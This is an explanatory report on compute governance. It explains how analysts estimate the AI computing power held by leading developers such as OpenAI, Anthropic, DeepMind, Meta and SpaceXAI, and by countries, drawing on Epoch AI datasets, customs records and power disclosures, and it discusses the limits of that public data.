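# Compute governance questions that public data cannot answer

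## What does compute governance need to know, and why is public data not enough?

Compute governance is the use of compute, the computing power that goes into developing and running AI systems, as a tool of AI policy. For the most capable systems, compute means specialised chips, which companies install by the tens of thousands in data centres. Governments can count these chips, subsidise them or keep them from particular buyers, and so influence who builds advanced AI and under what rules.

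Compute governance relies mainly on two kinds of policy, training-compute thresholds and export controls. A threshold is a number of arithmetic operations, and if a developer uses more than that to train a model, the law presumes that the model needs extra scrutiny, such as safety tests or a report to the government. The United States set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in an October 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Other governments have set their own. Export controls forbid companies to sell certain chips, or the tools for making them, to certain buyers or countries without a licence. The United States has applied them to advanced AI chips bound for China since October 2022 and has changed the terms several times.

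Both policies depend on disputed facts, which raise three kinds of questions. Questions about distribution concern who holds the compute and in which countries. Questions about thresholds concern which models cross the legal line, and whether those are the models that could do the most harm. Questions about the effect of controls concern how many restricted chips still reach China, and whether Chinese developers would be further ahead without the controls. Officials have to act with poor answers to all of them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, the think tank interface's summary of a paper by more than 30 experts, describes a shortage of the technical information needed to see where intervention is necessary and to judge which policies work.

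### FLOP and H100-equivalents

The size of a training run is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. Epoch AI, a research institute whose datasets supply many of the public figures in this field, counts a combined multiply-and-add as two FLOP, to match how chipmakers usually report speed. It does not adjust for numerical precision, so an operation on 8-bit numbers counts the same as one on more precise 16-bit numbers.

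FLOP measure work done. A chip's speed is a rate, in FLOP per second, and a simple product connects the two:

training compute = number of chips × rated speed × running time × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of its rated speed that a chip delivers in practice. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) assumes 30% utilisation in a cost estimate for Nvidia's H100 chip, which is rated at 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At that rate, 20,000 H100s need about 195 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, while at 45% utilisation they need about 130. An outsider who saw the cluster run for 130 days and knew everything about it except its utilisation could not tell whether the model's training had used 10²⁶ operations or only two thirds of that.

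Companies own a mix of chips, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the ratio by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is rated at about 2.3 times an H100, so one million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. The chips sold worldwide totaled more than 15 million H100e by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

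Epoch AI calls rated speed, the figure on a chip's specification sheet, an imperfect proxy. A chip with too little memory bandwidth sits idle while it waits for data. Chips that share a training run must constantly exchange results, so a slow network holds all of them back. Utilisation also varies with the software and the skill of the engineers. Ignoring these factors can make a large difference. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as on FLOP per second, for the work of running finished models (inference). On that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while rated 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Any estimate of how fast compute is growing therefore needs to specify what the compute is for.

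Even the specifications of some chips are uncertain. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) reports figures for Huawei's Ascend 910B, a leading Chinese AI chip, that range from 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second depending on the variant. It lists no published 8-bit rating for the chip's successor, the 910C, and uses an assumed value of about twice the 16-bit rating.

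### Why compute looked like a good handle

The standard case for compute governance comes from Sastry, Heim and their seventeen co-authors. They started from four inputs to AI development, which are data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Once someone publishes a dataset or an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. People's skill is hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit how a state may control skilled people. Compute is a physical good, and Sastry and colleagues argued that three properties make it easier to govern.

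Compute is detectable because training an advanced model takes thousands of chips in one place, with the power and cooling to match. By one estimate, a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling. Compute is excludable because whoever possesses a chip can refuse to let others use it, and two users cannot have the same processing time. It is quantifiable because chips can be counted and their speed, memory and bandwidth measured. A concentrated supply chain strengthens all three properties. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

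The argument about detectability has held up because the sites have become far bigger. You et al. estimated that an Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, would have about one million Trainium2 chips in operation by January 2026, or roughly 670,000 H100e. They could make this estimate because satellites can photograph the campus and Amazon had announced the number of chips.

Sastry and colleagues conceded several weaknesses. An owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial facility, though this would cost more. Most large data centres hold general-purpose computers, so a picture of a building doesn't show whether it contains AI chips, let alone which models run on them. Compute is also a poor guide to small, specialised models. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a shorter summary of the same work, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold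 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human. Its training took fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 needed. They also point out that several of the co-authors worked at OpenAI, and say that suspicion about this is healthy.

### What reaches the public

Compute can be measured by people with access to the right records. Nvidia knows how many chips it has shipped, a cloud company knows who rents its machines, and a developer can calculate the FLOP of a training run from its own logs. The public sees only part of this information. Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that AI companies' publications often leave out the exact amount of compute, and that outsiders can usually get only a rough sense of who has a lot of it. They called this kind of open-source intelligence "coarse-grained" and insufficient on its own.

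In 2021, researchers studying compute trends already had to build their own dataset first, because developers rarely published the total compute used for a model or the money spent on it. Little had changed by 2026. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers the largest American developers and reports that they rarely disclose exactly which chips they have available. Chipmakers disclose little more, although Nvidia has released some totals for its two recent chip generations, Hopper and Blackwell.

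Coverage of individual machines is even thinner. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) presents a dataset of large AI clusters that covered an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance as of March 2025. Its compilers believe the split between countries is still broadly representative. They may be right, but only if the missing 80–90% resembles what owners disclosed, and clusters with secretive owners are more likely to be missing. US Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch AI's data to chart national computing capacity and warned readers to treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds. They left China out of their chart of planned clusters because they lacked information.

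### Four reasons why a question stays open

"There is no public data" can describe quite different situations, and the remedy depends on which one applies.

Some facts that compute governance needs are never recorded. A chipmaker records the first buyer of a chip. If that buyer resells it and the next owner ships it abroad, no register records the move, and there may be no document linking the chip's serial number to its present location. Sastry and colleagues suggest an international registry of AI chips as one way to create such a record.

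In other cases the record exists but its holder keeps it secret. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the office in the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, knows which licences it has granted. Outsiders got a fuller view in November 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records of approvals for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips intended for China, as EconoTimes reported in *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Someone with the authority to publish the records had to release them, and new data collection would not have helped.

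A company or government may also publish a figure that is too coarse to use. AMD reports a single revenue figure for its data centre business, combining AI chips with ordinary server processors. In the second quarter of 2025 that figure was $3.24 billion. You and colleagues estimated that AI chips made up 25–40% of it, or $0.8–1.3 billion. To convert revenue into a number of chips, they also needed prices, and they put the price of one of the main models, the MI325X, at $10,000 to $20,000. If AMD had sold only that model, it could have sold anywhere from 40,000 to 130,000 chips that quarter. It actually sold several models in unknown proportions. AMD could remove much of this uncertainty by adding one line to its accounts.

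The hardest questions are causal, such as whether export controls slowed Chinese developers down. A record of every chip that entered China since 2022, with its date, owner and use, would show what those developers had. Measuring the effect of the controls also requires knowing what developers would have had without the controls, the counterfactual, which no one can observe. Before-and-after comparisons can easily mislead. Sastry and colleagues note, for example, that some observers point to China's work towards its own chip supply chain well before October 2022, so later progress in Chinese chipmaking is not simply a reaction to the controls. Barnard and Robertson include the likely impact of the chip controls on China in *AI governance and strategy*, a list of open research problems. They also observe that the causal effects of regulation in general are difficult to estimate credibly because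 natural experiments, in which chance or circumstance exposes some groups to a policy and spares others, are hard to find.

Answering a single question can mean overcoming several of these obstacles in turn. For example, the release of the licence records ended the secrecy about approvals, but the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped", so they do not establish how many chips arrived. Delivery records could settle that, but they would not show what difference the chips made to Chinese AI.

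### The raw materials of public estimates

Researchers who want a number anyway have to assemble it from evidence that other people produced for other purposes:

- Company accounts give revenue, which analysts divide by an estimated price per chip to get a count.
- Customs records give the value of goods that cross a border, and a comparison of two countries' records of the same trade can expose discrepancies, as when Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China had recorded about six times as much in server imports from Malaysia as Malaysia had recorded in exports to China.
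- Satellite images and permits reveal the location, size and power supply of large data centres, though usually not who is using the chips inside.
- Leaks and press reports supply prices, orders and production figures that companies do not announce, and they often conflict: for Huawei's 2024 output of the Ascend 910B, You and colleagues found several estimates of 400,000 to 450,000 chips and one, from the *Financial Times*, of 200,000.
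- Indictments describe particular smuggling operations in detail, and together with journalism they supply most of the evidence that Epoch AI has on chips diverted to China, but by their nature they cover only cases that prosecutors discovered.

Analysts usually combine such material with a Monte Carlo estimate. They give each uncertain input a range (a price between $10,000 and $20,000, say), then have a computer draw a random value for every input and calculate the result, many times over. The middle of the results becomes the central estimate, and the range that contains 90% of them becomes the reported interval. For chip sales, the top of most of Epoch AI's intervals is about twice the bottom.

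Such an interval reflects only the uncertainty that the analyst modeled. If the true price lay outside the assumed range, or the model omitted a whole category of sales, more random draws would not reveal the error. Epoch AI acknowledges "some guesswork" in its ranges for developers' compute. Independent estimates could help check such figures, and several exist for some quantities, such as Huawei's production. For many others, the public figures originate with Epoch AI, so a match between a central bank's chart and Epoch AI's own is not evidence that either is correct.

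## How much computing power does each leading AI developer own or use?

Most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use. OpenAI rents nearly all of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. Google and Meta own enormous numbers of chips, but their AI labs share them with the rest of the company. Both companies run large models that choose which advertisements and posts people see, and Google also rents chips to outsiders, including Anthropic. Identifying who could train the next frontier model therefore requires a list of chip users, for which a list of owners is a poor substitute.

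Epoch AI has built two other datasets from *AI Chip Sales*. *AI Chip Owners* estimates who bought the chips, and *AI Chip Users*, launched in September 2026, estimates how much compute five American developers have access to. An error in the sales figures can therefore carry through to both.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American data centre operators (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), known as hyperscalers, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google held the equivalent of about five million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

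The dataset assigns Google's TPUs to Google and Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon. Nvidia's chips, which make up most of the world's compute, are harder to assign because Nvidia rarely says how many each customer bought. Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts from Nvidia's statements to investors that large cloud providers accounted for about half of its data centre revenue in most quarters of 2025. It then divides that revenue among companies using estimates from analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia, whose figures for 2024 imply about 21% for Microsoft, 11% for Meta and 8% each for Amazon and Google.

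No comparable analyst figures existed for most of 2025, so Epoch AI adjusted the old shares until they fitted Nvidia's totals and the buyers' capital spending. If Meta's share had stayed at 11%, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending during an AI building boom. Epoch AI thought this unlikely and raised the share to about 13%.

The biggest customers' share of revenue also slightly understates their share of chips, because they pay less per chip. If hyperscalers buy a fraction h of all chips and pay a fraction d less per chip than everyone else, each dollar they spend buys (1 − hd)/(1 − d) times as many chips as the average dollar. If they buy half the chips at a discount of 5–10%, they get 3–6% more chips per dollar than average.

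CoreWeave is one of the few companies on which this kind of reasoning can be checked, because it is publicly listed and does little besides rent out AI chips. It reported 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024, but in 2025 it gave quarterly updates only in megawatts. From those updates, Epoch AI estimated that CoreWeave was running about 497,000 chips by the end of 2025. At typical rental prices, such a fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion that year, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

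The estimate for Amazon was less accurate. You and colleagues reasoned from the size of two large campuses that Amazon had probably deployed two to three million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. Amazon then disclosed its own figure, and in March 2026 Epoch AI cut its estimate from about 2.5 million to about 1.4 million, according to the *Changelog* (2026) for its sales data. The new estimate is well below the original range. Epoch AI has also lowered its figure for the Amazon campus in Indiana at the end of 2025, from about one million chips to about 700,000. Earlier, in January 2026, it had raised its estimate of the compute in Google's TPUs by 36%, although its estimate of the number of chips rose by only 5%, because experts had persuaded it that Google moved to newer models faster than it had assumed.

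Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for its ownership data reports that in April 2026 Epoch found it had counted about one million H100e of Oracle's chips twice, which had inflated the world total by about 5%. An error of that size would make a true share of 71% appear to be 68%, so errors of this kind have little effect on the measured concentration of ownership.

### OpenAI: from gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has directly disclosed its total capacity over time. Its figures, given in electrical power, are 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and an estimated 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how to convert the 2025 figure into a number of chips.

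To convert the 1.9 GW figure, Epoch AI first has to estimate how much of it is IT power, which runs the computing equipment. OpenAI did not specify whether the figure covers only IT power or the whole facility, including cooling and other overheads. A facility may draw 1.1 to 1.7 times its IT power. Epoch AI puts a 90% probability on IT power, since the industry usually quotes capacity that way, and 10% on facility power. It also allows for a rounding error of up to 50 megawatts (MW) in either direction and for possible error in OpenAI's internal figure. The resulting estimate of IT power is about 1,950 MW, with a 90% interval of 1,441 to 2,291 MW.

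How much computing power 1,950 MW represents depends on which chips used it. In its usual server, an H100 accounts for 1,275 watts and a GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, for 1,833 watts. Epoch AI adds about 14% for network switches and other shared equipment. A GB200 counts as 2.53 H100e, so a megawatt provides about 1,210 H100e with GB200s and about 690 with H100s. OpenAI's 1,950 MW would therefore have meant 1.3 million H100e if it had used only H100s and 2.4 million if it had used only GB200s.

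OpenAI has not published its mix of chips. Epoch AI assumes that the mix OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia sold outside China, after a delay of half a quarter to two quarters for installation. The assumption is reasonable for 2025, when OpenAI used Nvidia chips almost exclusively and mostly rented them on contracts lasting several years. Nvidia only began to sell Blackwell chips around the end of 2024, so a longer delay means fewer of them were running by the end of 2025. With all these uncertainties combined, the estimate for OpenAI is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

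This method will work less well for later years because Nvidia's sales mix does not cover the other chips OpenAI has agreed to use, which include chips from AMD and Amazon and a custom chip made with Broadcom. Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, reported that TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457 MW of AMD capacity, about a quarter of the power of OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025.

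### A second estimate from spending

Cloud spending gives another estimate of the same quantity. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. At $1.50 an hour, a plausible price for a long contract in 2025, one H100e costs about $13,100 a year, so $16.3 billion pays for an average of 1.24 million H100e. The fleet was growing quickly, so it must have been larger than that by December. Epoch AI divides its estimate of OpenAI's spending rate at the end of the year by prices at the time and gets 1.64 million H100e, only 6% below the estimate based on power.

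The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024.

| OpenAI's compute | From power (90% interval) | From spending (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 H100e (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 H100e (297,000–773,000) |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million H100e (1.24–2.17 million) | 1.64 million H100e (1.14–2.41 million) |

For 2024, the estimate from spending is about a third higher than the estimate from power, though the intervals still overlap widely. As a result, OpenAI's estimated compute growth during 2025 is about 4.5-fold using the power figures but 3.2-fold using spending. Epoch AI prefers the power method because OpenAI disclosed its capacity on particular dates, while a yearly bill has to be converted into a rate of spending on 31 December.

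The close match for 2025 is also weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) interprets OpenAI's gigawatts as IT power partly because this agrees better with the estimate from cloud prices. If OpenAI meant facility power, its compute could have been up to about 30% smaller. Because the spending figures influenced the assumption behind the power estimate, they aren't a fully independent test of it.

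### Anthropic: two clues that disagree

Anthropic has not published its capacity in gigawatts. The best figure comes from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, compared with OpenAI's 1.9 GW. OpenAI has an interest in looking well ahead of a competitor and may not have had good information, so Epoch AI gives Anthropic's capacity a wide range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW.

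Anthropic's fleet also needs a different conversion because it combines Nvidia chips with Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium2. Epoch AI assumes that Trainium2 used about half of the power, and that it provides 754 H100e per megawatt, compared with 977 for the other chips. This gives an estimate of 1.19 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 0.84 to 1.72 million. The exact mix makes little difference, since raising Trainium2's share of the power from 20% to 80% lowers the central estimate only from 1.3 to 1.11 million.

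Anthropic's cloud spending suggests a much smaller company. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, which is 42% of what OpenAI spent. Later evidence supports this figure. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reported that the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 put compute and infrastructure costs at 160% of revenue for 2025. If revenue was $4.5 billion, as the press had reported, those costs would be $7.2 billion, or 44% of OpenAI's spending, which is still well below three quarters.

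One of Epoch AI's explanations for the gap is that Trainium2 delivers less compute per watt than the Blackwell chips in OpenAI's fleet. This accounts for only a small part of the difference, since Anthropic's estimated compute is still 68% of OpenAI's after conversion to H100 equivalents.

Timing probably matters more. A yearly bill reflects the average fleet during the year, while the gigawatt figure is for the fleet at the end of it. If Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, its bill would be low relative to its December fleet. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic's Trainium capacity in the first quarter of 2025 was about 15% of its fourth-quarter capacity, which fits this explanation well.

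Anthropic may also pay less for each unit of compute. You et al. cite an estimate that a Trainium2 chip costs Amazon about $4,000, while an H100 sells for more than $20,000, although the Trainium2 has about two thirds of the H100's rated speed. How much of the saving Amazon passes on to Anthropic is not public. Finally, the memo and the cloud bill may count different things.

Estimates of data centre capacity provide some independent evidence. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's campus in Indiana held about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025, presumably all or mostly for Anthropic. A campus in Mississippi held about 200,000 more, which Anthropic probably also used. If Anthropic's compute had been 42% of OpenAI's, it would have had about 730,000 H100e, and these two sites would have supplied nearly all of it. Anthropic also rented significant numbers of Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere, so its total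 was probably higher than 730,000. This favours the memo, but it depends on the Indiana estimate, which Epoch AI has already cut by almost a third.

Anthropic's growth is even more uncertain. Epoch AI had no power figure for the end of 2024, so it estimated 209,000 H100e from spending. The 2025 figure of 1.19 million H100e implies almost sixfold growth, but it is based on power, and spending and power data are known to conflict for Anthropic.

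Epoch AI defines "Anthropic's compute" and "OpenAI's compute" differently. Both companies' models also run on cloud providers' own services, which customers can use without dealing with the developer. Epoch AI counts the chips that run Anthropic's models on these services, which Anthropic pays for. It leaves out the equivalent chips at Microsoft, which OpenAI did not pay for and which may amount to as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet.

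The prospectus has improved the financial data. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. But Anthropic runs its models on four families of chips, now including AMD's, so its spending is no easier to convert into H100e than before. Anthropic has also begun to lease chips directly and place them in data centres that partners run for it, which will make it even harder to distinguish owners from users.

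### Google DeepMind and Meta: no bill to look at

OpenAI and Anthropic buy their compute from other companies, and evidence of these purchases appears in contracts, financial accounts and leaks. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs get most of theirs from their parent companies, Google and Meta. No outside contract shows how many chips each parent assigns to its lab, and neither parent publishes the number.

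For DeepMind, Epoch AI begins with the five million H100e that Google owned at the end of 2025. It estimates that about 69% of these were up and running, or 3.4 million. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, without making clear whether that means half of the chips, the power or the money. The cloud half includes some of DeepMind's work, because businesses that pay to use its Gemini models do so through Google Cloud. DeepMind's share of the total is therefore

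cloud share × DeepMind's part of the cloud half + (1 − cloud share) × DeepMind's part of the other half

Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's share at 35% of the cloud half of Google's compute and 57% of the other half, or 46% of the total, which is 1.58 million H100e. It says both percentages require "significant guesswork". The plausible ranges are 20–60% for the cloud half and 40–80% for the other. Even if the size of Google's fleet were known exactly, DeepMind's compute could be anywhere from about 1.0 million H100e, with both shares at the low end, to 2.4 million, with both at the high end. That range is nearly as wide as Epoch AI's 90% interval of 1.01 to 2.55 million, so better counts of Google's chips would do little to narrow the interval.

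Outside evidence on the split is limited and partly inconsistent. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported $16.76 billion of expenses in 2025 in a category that is mostly shared AI research, but the category also includes legal costs and philanthropy, and much of the research money pays for staff. SemiAnalysis attributes about 40% of Google's compute to DeepMind's research and training alone. Adding the chips that run Gemini for consumers could easily raise DeepMind's share above half of the company's total, which would leave none of the non-cloud half for Google's many other uses of AI.

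Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e, of which perhaps 1.7 million were operating. Its advertising and content recommendations, which earn most of its money, run on the same kinds of chips as its AI lab. In early 2025 Meta said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, but that spending included buildings and equipment unrelated to AI. Analysts have put the lab's share of the compute at roughly half. Epoch AI uses a range of 33–80%, which it calls "vibe-sy", and adds a small amount for chips Meta had begun renting from cloud companies. It estimates the lab's total at just under one million H100e.

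SpaceXAI, which was called xAI until Elon Musk's SpaceX acquired it, is the easiest of the five developers to estimate. At the end of 2025, almost all of its compute was at two sites near Memphis, Colossus 1 and 2, and company statements and satellite images give a fairly precise idea of what they contained.

| Developer | Compute available, end of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
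| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's purchases, guessed internal share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A competitor's memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's purchases, guessed internal share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | Company statements and satellite images |

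The figures include computing power used for both research and serving users. The split between the two is known only roughly, even for OpenAI, which used about half its computing power for each in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

### Most AI compute is outside the frontier labs

The central estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100e. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, but some were still in transit or waiting to be installed. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were operating, and the five developers used 38% of them. Epoch AI, using more tentative figures, had also concluded in May 2026 that the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, with OpenAI using 10–15%. The rest presumably went to smaller developers, openly released models, recommendation systems, image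 and video generation, and scientific uses, though nobody has a full breakdown.

The conclusion depends on how long installation takes. If it takes two quarters, only about 12 million H100e were operating, and the same 6.1 million would be half the total. A longer delay would also reduce the estimates for DeepMind and Meta, which Epoch AI derives from chips sold, so "probably under half" is still a fair summary for that date.

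It may not stay true for long. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025, and Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, the two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their fleets every year while the world's total triples, which would give them about 80% within five years.

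### Which comparisons hold up

Some conclusions hold despite these uncertainties. Each of the five developers had between about 0.6 and 2.5 million H100e at the end of 2025, so the orders of magnitude are reliable. A few American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and no revision so far has come close to changing that. OpenAI had at least one and a half times as much compute as SpaceXAI, even comparing the bottom of OpenAI's interval with the top of SpaceXAI's.

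OpenAI was also very probably ahead of Anthropic, although their intervals overlap. Epoch AI points out in its guide to the ownership data that overlap can be misleading when two estimates share a source of error. For example, if the assumed power draw of an Nvidia server is wrong, the estimates for both companies will be off in the same direction. The memo and the cloud bills both show OpenAI ahead, though by different amounts.

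Public data cannot show whether OpenAI or DeepMind had more computing power. Their central estimates are 10% apart, and DeepMind's interval extends well below and well above OpenAI's estimate. It is similarly unclear whether Meta had more than Anthropic.

Most changes from one quarter to the next also cannot be measured with this evidence. Chipmakers record a sale when they deliver chips to their immediate customer, often a server assembler, and the chips start running weeks or months later. This delay varies. CoreWeave needed about three months to install new hardware in early 2025 but only weeks by the end of the year, while overheating delayed many Blackwell systems across the industry. A surge in operating compute may therefore reflect faster installation of chips bought long before.

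The developer using a chip can change even when the chip's location and owner do not. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. The deal transferred the use of a large amount of compute from one frontier developer to another, but SpaceX still owns the chips, and satellite images would show the same buildings. The public learned of the deal because the companies announced it.

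All these estimates lack a count of how many chips of each model a developer could use on a given day. The cloud companies hold such counts for their tenants, and Google and Meta could compile them for their own labs, either voluntarily or because a reporting rule required it. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the counts would remove the need to interpret gigawatt figures, guess the mix of chips or assume a price. For DeepMind and Meta, the counts would also require a rule for assigning shared chips, such as those that run Gemini inside Google Search, because they could reasonably be assigned in more than one way.

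## How is AI computing power divided among countries?

A country's compute can mean the chips on its soil, the chips its companies own anywhere in the world, or the chips its companies use. The last includes remote access to chips in other countries, usually rented from a cloud company.

Suppose an American company owns a data centre in Malaysia and rents all of it to a Chinese AI developer. The chips are Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by use. Each way of counting them matters for a different kind of power. Malaysia can inspect the building or cut off its electricity. The United States can forbid the owner from serving that customer. The Chinese developer can train a model there until the contract ends.

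Judging whether China could train a frontier model requires knowing how much AI compute it uses, but almost all published estimates divide compute by location or ownership. Those two methods give similar results for the United States. American companies, including CoreWeave and SpaceX as well as the hyperscalers, owned at least three quarters of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and 72% was in the United States, according to customs records. Published estimates of China's share vary much more, from about 5% to about 15%.

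### Lists of known clusters

One way to measure compute by location is to list the large clusters and add up their performance. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* records the chips, owner, location and starting date of systems found in company announcements, news reports and the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers that owners enter voluntarily. It includes only systems on a single campus with at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system at the time. By this count, the United States had about 75% of the total performance in March 2025, China about 15% and the European Union just under 5%.

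The dataset's coverage is 10–20% overall but varies greatly between companies. It includes 43% of Meta's estimated stock of chips, 20% of Microsoft's, 10% of Amazon's and none of Apple's. It includes 20–37% of the H100s that Nvidia had produced but less than 4% of Google's TPUs, because Google rarely publicises where it installs them. The compilers warn that, with so much missing, adding a single system can noticeably change the distribution.

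They still consider the country shares robust, mainly because of a check against outside data. The market research firm IDC had estimated the total 16-bit performance of China's AI chips, and the dataset contained 10–20% of that total throughout 2020–2024. The dataset's coverage of China was therefore similar to its coverage of the United States.

The American systems in the dataset had 4.8 times the 16-bit performance of the Chinese ones. This ratio would be accurate if the dataset covered the same share of each country's compute, but coverage could be anywhere from 10% to 20%. If the dataset captured 20% of American compute and 10% of Chinese compute, the true ratio would be 2.4. With the percentages reversed, it would be 9.6.

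A comparison by chip type is less reassuring, because the dataset captured only about 2% of the chips that Nvidia designed for sale in China, such as the A800, H800 and H20. Either IDC's total for China is too low, or the Chinese systems in the dataset run mostly on other chips.

Chinese sources are also harder to interpret. Announcements often leave out the chip type or the numerical precision. Some give one total for a computing zone with several campuses, and others count server racks. China stopped submitting systems to the Top500 in 2022, after earlier announcements had frequently led to American sanctions. In the dataset, China's share rises from about 20% in early 2019 to about 40% in early 2022 and then falls to 15%. The compilers are unsure whether the rise was real or came from gaps in their data.

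The shares also depend on the unit of measurement. The 75% and 15% are shares of 16-bit performance. The same paper also gives totals in H100e, based on each chip's speed at the lowest precision it supports: 850,000 for the United States, 110,000 for China and 50,000 for the European Union. By this measure, the United States has 7.7 times as much computing power as China (the paper's text gives "almost 9 times"), and China's share of the world total is at most 11%. Using lower precision nearly doubles the rated speed of the American systems but adds only about 15% to the Chinese total, which suggests that many Chinese clusters used chips with no faster 8-bit mode.

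### Customs records

Customs data can include chips whose owners never announced them. Epoch AI's Chip Imports explorer, launched in October 2026, combines customs records from many countries with estimates of domestic production. Since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself.

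The approach works because factories in Taiwan package almost all advanced AI chips, so most of the world's supply has to pass through Taiwanese customs. A Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), describes this reasoning, though it wrongly calls Epoch AI part of the University of Washington. It puts the American share at 78% for the first half of 2026 alone, and reports that China received about 18% of the chips but about 10% of the compute. If both figures for China are right, the average chip there had about half the rated speed of the average chip elsewhere.

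Customs officers record AI chips under the standard product code for processors, 8542.31, which also covers the simple controllers in cars and household appliances. Demand for AI chips took off in 2023, but imports under this code fell from $356 billion in 2022 to $304 billion in 2023, according to OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows*, because buyers of ordinary chips had built up too much stock.

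Many AI chips cross borders inside servers, and the trade codes for servers have the same problem. World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain* warns that the codes it uses cannot separate AI accelerators from ordinary chips and PCs, and that a change in value may reflect prices as well as quantities. An analyst can look for shipments with an unusually high price per machine, but still has to guess which chips are inside and how many.

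Re-exports can cause the same hardware to be counted more than once. A chip may leave Taiwan for one country, go into a server in another and end up in a data centre in a third. If Singapore imports $1 billion of servers and sends $800 million of them on to Malaysia, the two countries' imports add up to $1.8 billion for hardware worth $1 billion. Hong Kong was the largest importer of processors in 2023 because so many chips pass through it. Subtracting re-exports corrects the double counting, but only if exporters declare the goods and their destination truthfully.

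Juniewicz found a mismatch between Chinese and Malaysian records, which shows that exporters do not always declare truthfully. Even an accurate customs record covers only the border crossing, not who owns the chips a year later, who rents them or whether anyone has switched them on.

### One data centre in Inner Mongolia

Analysts can answer some of these questions by studying a single site. If satellite images and public documents show a data centre's power supply and type of chip, an analyst can estimate the number of chips from the power supply, much as Epoch AI did for OpenAI.

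Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site near Memphis and the largest AI data centre in the world. The Horinger site uses Huawei's own Ascend chips.

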